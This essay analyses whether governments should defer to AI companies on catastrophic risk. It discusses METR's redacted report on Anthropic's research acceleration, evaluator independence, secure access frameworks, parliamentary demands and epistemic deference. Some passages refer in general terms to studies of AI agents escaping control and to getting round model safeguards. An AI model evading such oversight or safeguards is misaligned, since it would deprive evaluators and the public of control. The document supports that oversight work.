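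Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Readers can see the AECI scores, so dprkay could redraw the graph and suggest another interpretation. But they can't examine METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration, because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted them. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to examine both judgments, but it has to take them largely on trust.

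METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish conceded that this made the report harder to verify, but defended the redactions as a way to keep commercially valuable details from competitors.

METR has published assessments with far fewer restrictions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The study examined whether agents might escape control. A study of why research has become faster is likely to involve more trade secrets, so the contrast does not prove that Anthropic's later redactions were excessive.

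Anthropic let METR examine much of the underlying evidence, so METR did not have to defer to Anthropic's conclusion, and it disagreed about the early warning threshold. But everyone else now has to defer to METR on the points that Anthropic redacted. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report and had to reason from the public version.

Cotra had described this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside evaluators cannot yet work like auditors who check accounts against agreed rules, because the science of loss of control is too immature. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an evaluator can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Evaluators therefore have to use judgment, and readers who can't see the evidence have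 no good way to tell whether that judgment is sound.

### How independent METR is

Donations fund METR, although AI companies give it access and tokens. In an earlier report, METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some AI lab staff.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes that disclosure and concludes that METR is not independent enough for the job. Gyges argues that, by the standards for accountants, an evaluator who had lived with or dated the people under review would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The essay appeared in September, before METR's report, so it doesn't identify an error in the findings.

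Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more clearly than the operational one, since nobody can assess a company from inside without its cooperation.

METR's record counts in its favour because it publicly criticised a company whose cooperation it needed for future work. In May it told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate, and in November it questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own early warning.

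It is hard to say whether any bias in the November report would be toward or away from a finding of rapid acceleration. Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development while METR was doing its research, and such a finding supported that call. It might also have appealed to investors, but it brought Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy and invited scrutiny from governments.

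A second team could read the same material and make its own estimates before seeing METR's, to test how much the conclusions depend on METR. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October and is working with two other evaluators, the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If SecureBio or Accenture had the necessary expertise and the same access, its agreement with METR would give readers some evidence about the redacted material without Anthropic having to publish it.

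## Which secrecy can be lifted, and at what cost

Anthropic showed METR much confidential evidence about its research, then kept most of the important parts out of METR's public report. The company evidently thought those parts were too sensitive to publish, but not too sensitive to show to any outsider. Whether outsiders can overcome an advantage that rests on secrecy depends on who could do harm with the information and whether an assessor can see it without exposing it to those people.

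### Reasons for keeping evidence secret

When Anthropic announced its arrangements for evaluators in October, it gave two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a small indication of how often each reason applies. Of five redactions it sorted by purpose, four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety.

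**Trade secrets.** A company can share a trade secret confidentially without destroying it, as publication would, but sharing carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words can use them to work out details of its size and architecture. Evaluators who review several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, such as which approaches failed, even if a contract forbids them to pass on documents.

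**Helping rivals go faster.** If a company publishes a way to speed up AI research, every developer can use it, including the least careful. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. This is a stronger moral reason than protecting profits, because the public would share the harm. It is also hard to check, since a company that cared only about profit would redact the same passages. Under either motive, the concern is that other developers would use the passages, which doesn't rule out showing them to a regulator.

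Withholding information from rivals can also slow safety work. Cotra argues that AI companies learn about one another's methods mainly from publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at these companies read rivals' system cards and risk reports to see how others handle monitoring or alignment training, but the documents are usually less useful than they could be because they lack detail.

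**Misuse.** A test report might include a working attack on a common browser, or a way past the filters that block questions about biological weapons. Publishing either would help attackers. A company can show both to a vetted evaluator, although Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could misuse a model that has no safeguards. Some of this secrecy is temporary, because a company can publish a browser attack once the flaw is fixed.

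**Theft of model weights.** A company can't take back weights that someone has copied, so it has strong reason not to publish them or send them to an evaluator's own computers. It can still let the evaluator use the model on the company's servers, but this makes the evaluator a target for thieves who want its login details. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

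No company gives embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, but it can still influence what evaluators publish. In its pilot study of four companies, METR offered participants a "silent exit" and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices were reasonable for a pilot that needed volunteers, but a government choosing which company's models to allow into its hospitals would want those comparisons.

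It can be hard to tell whether a company is withholding information to avoid embarrassment or for a better reason. For example, Brinsa quotes a sentence from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report about the chance that AI had more than doubled the pace of research. There is no evidence that Anthropic left it out of the public version to avoid bad publicity, but a competitor could not have used it to train a better model, so the usual commercial reason for secrecy seems weak.

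None of these reasons rules out all confidential sharing. The risk of theft comes closest, but it is only a reason to keep the weights where they are. Deciding who to share with and how is harder.

### What each channel can carry

| Channel | What it can pass on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Figures, documents and methods | Criminals and competitors can read them too |
| Structured remote access | The model's behaviour and, with deeper permissions, its internals | It does not by itself reveal the company's logs, security or staff know-how |
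| Government institute | Tests of unreleased models, informed by secret intelligence about attackers | The company may be free to refuse, and the results may stay secret |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, tools and conversations with staff | Readers have to trust the evaluators |
| Legal compulsion | Documents and testimony that a company would rather withhold | It works poorly across borders and transfers little know-how |

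Publication is the only channel that lets everyone check the reasoning. Cotra adds that it gives a company less to gain from hiring a friendly investigator. She accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

Structured remote access lets an evaluator use the model through a controlled connection without being able to copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and supervised reading rooms. More ambitious technical methods would let someone verify a claim about a model without seeing the underlying data, but they are still too slow for very large computations. Safeguards also take up the company's staff time,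 which is a burden, especially just before a release, but this is more a reason to plan ahead than to refuse access.

Charnock and colleagues report that the "appropriate" access that companies owe evaluators under the European Union's Code of Practice may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The Code does not explain what these mean in practice, so they proposed three access levels to match:

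| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | Wording in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | The state of the art |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative processes |

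Matching the levels to the Code is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, not an official one. It exposes a weakness in the rule, because a company could offer AL1 for a much more capable model and still argue that it had followed best practice. Choosing a level by the size of the capability jump is also difficult in practice, because the company usually measures that jump first and an evaluator may need its internal results to know which level to request.

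The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, approached the problem from the security side. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and on consultations with experts, 39 people in all, including some from frontier companies. They set six types of access, from sending a model questions to using its computing infrastructure, against seven security risks:

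- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- getting round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

The matrix gives each combination an indicative severity rating and matches each risk with technical, procedural or contractual protections that developers, evaluators or both should provide. If a company says that outside access is too dangerous, an evaluator can use the matrix to ask which type of access creates which risk. For instance, an evaluator who only needs to read incident logs does not need permission to retrain the model. If the worry is that access will outlast the project, an account that expires largely solves the problem.

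Google supported the project. The ratings reflect expert judgment rather than counts of actual breaches, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their risks and ratings are not exhaustive. They left out access by government regulators and law enforcement, so the matrix gives no direct guidance on what a company should show a government.

Government institutes have tested many models. Hurel and colleagues report that Britain's AISI assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025. But what companies disclose to an institute does not necessarily reach the legislature. In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access before release, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give a running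 commentary on the models it tests.

The law can force a company to disclose information without its consent. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported in September that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation earlier that year and was expected to demand information in the coming weeks. CBS News reported in October that the commission had confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, which is better suited to cases of misleading customers than to cases of losing control of an AI agent.

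Legal compulsion works better for obtaining files than know-how. The laser scientists Collins studied volunteered little even to their visitors, and people answering under legal threat are unlikely to be more forthcoming. Including METR in the investigation may also lead companies to tell evaluators less, if they come to expect that a regulator can obtain whatever they share.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

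Embedded evaluators can ask the follow-up questions that a request for documents misses. Anthropic began giving six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

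METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. InternetUA lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about the architecture of Anthropic's models as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

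These terms are better than those for the study of Anthropic's research speed, under which the company could redact "any non-public information". A preset list makes it harder to remove something merely because it is awkward, and METR's freedom to call a redaction unjustified gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. How much the terms help still depends on how broadly Anthropic reads the categories, which outsiders cannot judge until METR has published under these terms.

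Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, since both kinds of evaluator can read internal records and ask staff to explain them. But bank examiners have the authority of a government that can penalise a bank for shutting them out, while METR is a non-profit working at Anthropic's invitation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports. Redactions can make even a well-run test hard to repeat.

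### Parliament asks for METR's report

In November 2026, a committee of British MPs tried to find out what Anthropic had redacted. Britain is a revealing case because it has one of the world's best-known AI testing institutes but, judging by the Epoch index, no frontier AI company.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, had just reported that AISI is not a regulator and that its work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. That cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or hear about incidents. The committee listed the lack of a legal power to demand access to models among ten gaps in British law. It also noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction.

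A voluntary arrangement can leave out the model a government most wants to test. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, although the company has worked with the institute on other models.

On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Byrne asked for the full text of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, or else an explanation of each redaction, by December 4.

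On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She gave this reason for all the redactions and did not explain them individually. White accepted that the decision "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. She also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which she described as serious.

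Byrne replied the same day in a second letter under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. No reply was public by December 5.

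White's reason applies much more strongly to publishing the report than to Byrne's second request. Members of a parliamentary committee don't train AI models, so they could speed up a rival only by leaking what they read. Anthropic had already shown the material to one outside organisation. The committee also has a legitimate purpose, since Byrne says it needs the evidence to judge the risks facing the country and its constituents.

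Anthropic could make a better case than the one in White's letter. METR is bound by an agreement and has staff who routinely handle secret material. Parliamentary privilege prevents a company from suing MPs over what they say in Parliament, so a promise of confidentiality from them would be harder to enforce. The committee has 11 members. If each independently had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 1%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a company might trust each reader and still worry about the group. If the committee received the report, other parliaments could ask for the same treatment, and granting it would add more readers.

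This argument supports limiting how the committee reads the report rather than withholding it entirely. Two members could read a numbered copy in a supervised room. If each posed the same 1% risk, the chance of a leak would fall to about 2%. Technical specialists from AISI could read it with them and explain it. Anthropic could also give a reason for each redaction, which Byrne first suggested as an alternative. METR's table of redacted evidence shows that at least some of this is possible without revealing the secrets.

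Parliament's main difficulty is that it has little leverage over Anthropic. The company controls the redacted evidence, and its refusal to share it doesn't show that outsiders couldn't understand it. Competent people in Britain could interpret it, and Anthropic has not suggested otherwise. The American government can subpoena companies on its territory. Britain could make access a condition of selling AI services to British customers, but a company might then release its products there late or not at all, and the condition would be harder to apply to a model that Anthropic uses only internally. Smaller countries have less to bargain with, and most have no equivalent of AISI.

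### The plan to share atomic energy

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, a much stronger monopoly than any country has in AI. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on how to control them. A panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, drafted its proposals. The panel included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

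The consultants held a view much like the claim that only people at the frontier can judge its dangers. They thought an international inspectorate that only policed other people's laboratories would fail, because atomic science was changing so fast that inspectors who did no research would soon be unable to recognise a new route to a bomb, and because talented scientists would be reluctant to spend their careers as police officers. They concluded that whoever guarded against the danger had to work at the forefront of atomic development.

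The consultants concluded from this that the world should share the frontier rather than defer to the United States. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium supplies and run the plants that made material for bombs. Nations could do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine, under licence. Violations would also be easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, inspectors could treat any national enrichment plant as a warning without having to prove what its owners intended. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

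Under the plan, the United States would also lift secrecy in stages, first disclosing what other countries needed to discuss the proposal intelligently, then releasing more as the Authority took over. This is a useful model for AI because an outside body does not need a company's entire training recipe to decide whether an inspection scheme makes sense.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Uranium is a material inspectors can weigh, and enriching it requires large plants, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights. Inspectors could count the specialised chips and data centres that large training runs need, but running stolen weights takes far less equipment. The consultants also relied on a fairly clear line between dangerous and safe activities. That was too optimistic even for atomic energy, where they hoped that "denaturing" nuclear fuel would make it very hard to use in bombs. The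 line is less clear in AI, because the same model can repair software or attack it.

Later experience also casts some doubt on the consultants' premise. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has checked nuclear material in many countries without building bombs. Its inspectors don't need to be leading weapons designers to measure whether uranium has gone missing. But the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and uncovering it afterwards took help from people with weapons experience. So inspectors outside the frontier can check a well-defined quantity but may struggle with a danger that nobody has declared. AI evaluators have fewer well-defined quantities to check, which makes the consultants' premise more plausible for AI than it was for much of nuclear inspection.

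The United States presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen to negotiate, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first. It objected to losing its veto and to giving an international body such extensive control over industry on its territory. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they went no further in the Security Council.

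Baruch's changes made agreement harder, though the original plan might have failed too. Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb, helped by information Klaus Fuchs passed to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The main dispute was over who should give up an advantage first. Neither side trusted the other enough to do so, and technical expertise could not settle the question.

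The British committee is now gathering evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. Negotiators would face a similar dispute, because countries without frontier companies would want to see the evidence before accepting limits, and the companies and their governments would want guarantees that it would stay secret before sharing it.

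## Whether better information justifies deference

Even if companies shared far more than they do now, their staff would know more than outsiders about their newest models, at least for a while. The argument for deference then depends on step 4, the claim that people who can't assess a risk soundly should defer to people who can. Philosophers have long asked whether laypeople should defer to doctors, physicists and other experts, and some think deference is often rational.

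### Trusting experts one cannot check

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read a study of it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such a belief can be rational, because a layperson may have no evidence for it but good reason to think that cancer researchers do. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because life is too short to check everything and some people could never learn the necessary mathematics.

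Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that laypeople may raise objections but should let the experts judge them.

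This is a strong case for step 4. An official who spent a month reading and then overruled OpenAI's engineers about Astra's abilities would probably be wrong more often than one who took their word.

But Hardwig thinks a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to experts who have a stake in the answer, are lying, won't admit a mistake or are giving in to peer pressure. He thinks these failings matter less among fellow experts, who can test an argument whoever makes it. One of the 99 physicists expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. When an AI company keeps its evidence secret, rival experts can't test its reasoning, so a bias is more likely to persist.

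The case for deference also depends on a condition that Hardwig mentions only in a footnote. Experts are more likely to be right when long study is both necessary and effective for answering the question. Months of work with Astra are clearly effective for finding out what it can do, but nobody has shown that they are effective for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and insiders disagree about that chance. When experts are divided, Hardwig thinks a layperson has to suspend belief or choose on some admittedly nonrational basis.

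### Choosing whom to believe

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and discusses five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' opinions of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Outsiders have some evidence of each kind about AI companies, though much of it is weak.

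Novices usually can't judge an expert's technical premises, but they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise, and warns that a polished debater can seem better informed than he is. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports let the public follow such an exchange. Readers need no training to judge some of METR's points, such as that a missing survey response is not a "no". Outsiders can't follow an argument this way if the company has redacted its main evidence.

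A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert might have noticed that the first was wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Employees of an AI company think for themselves, but they share data, colleagues and an employer, so they may also make the same errors. Agreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff should count for more than agreement within either company.

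No established qualification shows that someone can judge catastrophic AI risk. An official can ask METR or AISI how good a company's assessments are, but both rely on the company for access. Hardwig points out that asking one expert about another only extends a layperson's dependence on experts.

Interests are often easier to learn about than competence. Goldman cites a comparison in which 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference could be innocent, for instance if companies chose to study their more promising drugs. But Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, recall that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and expect AI developers to face similar incentives. Critics of AI developers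 have interests as well, since an organisation that raises money to prevent AI disasters benefits when donors are worried.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there could look up and check. Officials can check AI companies' forecasts about capabilities or the pace of research in the same way. If METR is right, Anthropic's published estimates of its own acceleration were more accurate than several outsiders' estimates.

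Nobody has a comparable record on catastrophes. Suppose a company puts the chance of one at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe would still be about 90%, compared with 99% if the company were right. Ten years without one would therefore do little to show whether the company had underestimated the danger tenfold. A good record on capabilities is a reason to trust the company about capabilities, but only weak evidence that it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

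### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

An official who has found an expert worth listening to still has to decide what to do with the expert's opinion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's judgment should replace one's own. Suppose the official is wrong more often than the expert, and responds by giving the expert's view extra weight without always following it. The official then makes mistakes at the expert's rate when the two end up agreeing, but at the old, higher rate when they still disagree. The official can do as well as the expert only by following the expert every time.

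In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) applies Raz's idea to belief. A person may treat someone else as an authority if they conscientiously judge that adopting the other's belief is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone. The authority's belief then replaces the person's other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. People tend to predict green 75% of the time, which makes them right in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

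Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks experts should be advisers whose testimony a listener weighs with everything else. She notes that a person could do even better than the rats by following an authority except when the authority's claim is highly doubtful. But noticing that a claim is doubtful means comparing it with one's own evidence. Zagzebski accepts that a patient would stop trusting a doctor who prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that the patient can see the prescription is absurd only by weighing it against what he already knows.

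Lackey also asks what someone should do when two authorities disagree, since neither opinion can then replace all other evidence. Officials already face this problem, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief scientists disagree about how much weight to give pretraining loss. She adds that someone who relies entirely on an authority has no reason to collect other evidence, and is left with little if the authority turns out to be unreliable. A government that deferred to a company for five years might have no evaluators of its own when it needed them.

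An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer solely because a very competent colleague said so. The oncologist may know the diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain the test results or respond if the patient challenges them. A minister who told parliament that the risk from a model was low solely because its developer had said so would be in the same position.

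Raz's argument assumes that the official has no other relevant information. That may be nearly true when judging a model's hacking skill, but it is false when judging the danger to a country's hospitals, which the official may know more about than the company does.

A better reason for letting an expert's judgment replace one's own is that people may weigh evidence badly. Lackey considers a man who is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs the colleague's opinion against his own beliefs, his sexism may distort the result. Similarly, a government that hopes a new data centre will bring jobs may always find some reason to discount a warning. It can guard against this by announcing in advance what evidence would make it act, which limits its discretion without handing the judgment to a company.

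### How much a warning should count

An official who treats testimony as evidence needs some idea of how far to move. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the official starts with a 10% chance that the risk from a model is high and a 90% chance that it is low. A source with no stake in the matter would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.3 if it were low. After a warning, Bayes' rule gives

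P(high | warning) = (0.9 × 0.10) ÷ (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 25%

If the source gains from alarm, it might issue a warning with probability 0.6 even when the risk is low. The same warning then raises the estimate to only 14%.

The calculation works the same way for a reassurance. If a source always either warns or reassures, the source with no stake reassures with probability 0.1 when the risk is high and 0.7 when it is low. A source that gains from calm might reassure with probability 0.5 when the risk is high and 0.9 when it is low.

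| Message | Source | Probability of the message if risk is high | Probability if risk is low | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No stake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Warning | Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Reassurance | No stake | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6% |
| Reassurance | Gains from calm | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.8% |
| Warning | Gains from calm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |

A government that had decided to act if the estimated risk reached 5% could relax after the first reassurance but not after the second. A warning raises the estimate most when it comes from a source that benefits when people are not worried, because such a source rarely raises a false alarm.

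It isn't clear which row describes an AI company. A company that wants to release a model benefits when people are calm about its risks, but it may also benefit when they are alarmed, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. With these numbers, the official's estimate after a company's warning could be 14% or 36%, depending on which motive is stronger. The official can judge which is stronger partly from the company's finances and past statements, without access to its models.

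A second warning from an independent source with no stake would raise the estimate from 25% to 50%. If the second source only repeated the first, the estimate should stay at 25%, as in Goldman's example of the guru.

### Reading what a company withholds

Officials can also learn something when a company withholds evidence it could show them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom (in Milgrom's case, in *Good News and Bad News*) developed the idea that buyers should be suspicious when a seller withholds information.

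Suppose every AI company has a verified safety score, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and can publish it at no cost. If nobody published, the public would assume each company had the average score of 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. The remaining companies would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and the process would continue until only the worst company had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and it means the public can conclude that a silent company has a score near zero.

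*Disclosure models* (2025), a set of course slides from Duke University, gives two reasons why this may fail. One is that publishing can itself harm a company. Suppose the harm equals a loss of 10 points. A company that scores 20 then gains nothing by publishing, because it would end up with 20 − 10 = 10, which is also the average of the silent companies between 0 and 20. If the harm were 30 points, every company below 60 would stay silent, and their average would be 30. The more harm publishing does, the less a company's silence suggests a low score.

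The other reason is that a company may have no evidence to disclose. If half the companies had never run the test, and publishing were free, the public should read silence as a score of about 41. A company with a bad result can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. Requiring companies to say which tests they have run would make this harder, even if they kept the scores private.

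*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence from healthcare, education and finance and finds that sellers often stay silent about quality instead of disclosing it as the unravelling argument predicts. This creates a need for third parties to measure and report quality.

Publishing has real drawbacks for AI companies, so officials shouldn't assume the worst about everything Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Sharing information confidentially has much smaller drawbacks, so a refusal to do that deserves more suspicion. But suspicion is a poor substitute for the evidence, because an official can trust a company less without learning what it found.

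Insiders' public statements can also reveal whether their private evidence is reassuring or alarming. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report on Anthropic surprised anyone. He pointed out that people with access to the secret information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that it was grim. He had already taken their alarm into account, so the report changed his views only slightly.

This inference uses insiders' statements as evidence without requiring anyone to adopt their conclusions. Its strength depends on whether the same people would have been alarmed even if the risk were low. Some joined Anthropic because they already feared AI, and worried employees have more reason to speak publicly than contented ones. If insiders would raise the alarm with probability 0.9 when the risk is high and 0.8 when it is low, an official who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high should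 raise that estimate only to about 11% after hearing their alarm. A sudden increase in alarm, or a specific claim that others can later check, is more informative.

Public alarm also gives little idea of how large a change is. An official could not have learned from it whether Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, both of which METR considered possible. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, so he does not treat alarm as a substitute for the underlying evidence either.

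### What frontier access does not supply

Someone with complete access to a frontier model would still lack much of the knowledge that a catastrophic risk assessment needs:

- **Attackers.** Intelligence agencies and police know more than AI companies about which groups want to cause mass harm, and how skilled they are. Barnett and Thiergart note that information about the most capable state attackers is classified, so evaluators can't be sure that they have tested a model as hard as a hostile state would.
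- **Pathogens.** An assessor needs to know how much harm different pathogens can cause and how people try to turn them into weapons. Anderljung and colleagues warn that only a few people in government may have some of this expertise, which makes it difficult to hire.
- **Infrastructure.** The engineers who run a power grid know which equipment they can't easily repair or replace, and how long the grid could operate without it.
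- **Institutions.** Health officials know how quickly their laboratories could detect an outbreak, and who has the authority to close an airport.

Suppose the chance of a successful attack in a given year is the product of three probabilities: that a model can do what the attack requires, that a capable group obtains it and tries, and that the defences fail. In this invented example, a company might know that the first probability is 0.9, but only that the second is between 0.01 and 0.1 and the third between 0.1 and 0.5. Its estimate of the overall risk would run from 0.09% to 4.5%, a fifty-fold range. A government might know that the second probability is 0.05 and the third is 0.3, but only that the first is between 0.1 and 0.9. Its range would be narrower, from 0.15% to 1.35%. If they combined what they knew, they would arrive at 1.35%. Better estimates cannot settle how much risk a country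 should accept.

This point is strongest for misuse. If the danger is instead that a company loses control of its own agent, insiders have more of the relevant information, but they still need help from people who understand the systems the agent might reach.

Defenders of deference can reply that outside specialists need the model too. A virologist who has only a system card can't tell whether the model would help an amateur through the hardest step of making a pathogen or make an error that ruins the work. A career expert on biological weapons might also underestimate how much practical guidance a model can give. This reply is correct, and it is why specialists outside the companies need access.

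But the company also needs the virologist to decide which step is hardest and whether the model's advice would work. Each depends on the other, so they have reason to assess the risk together. AISI's hardest hacking test is a partial example of this, because it combined OpenAI's models with the expertise of a security firm and a government agency.

A company could avoid depending on outsiders by hiring them. This works for many kinds of expertise. A former intelligence officer would bring useful judgment, but couldn't share secrets with colleagues who lack clearance and would no longer see new intelligence. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that any single team could have all the necessary expertise, because the models are complex and have many uses. Where secret information matters, it may be easier to bring a company's specialists and model into a government institute than to bring the intelligence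 into the company.

Joint assessment can become deference if the company controls the process. Anderljung and colleagues list four things a developer should not control alone: who the assessors are and how they are paid, which questions they ask, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. A virologist who may test a model only on tasks the company chose can add little to the company's own conclusion.

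Countries without frontier companies have local knowledge, which is a reason for them to take part in the assessment instead of accepting an American one. Officials in Nairobi are much better placed than Anthropic or the US government to find out how long a Kenyan hospital could manage without its computers. They may have less intelligence about foreign attackers than the US government, and they would still need someone to test the model with their systems in mind. They could give AISI or another institute a simulated hospital network for these tests, without hosting the model themselves.

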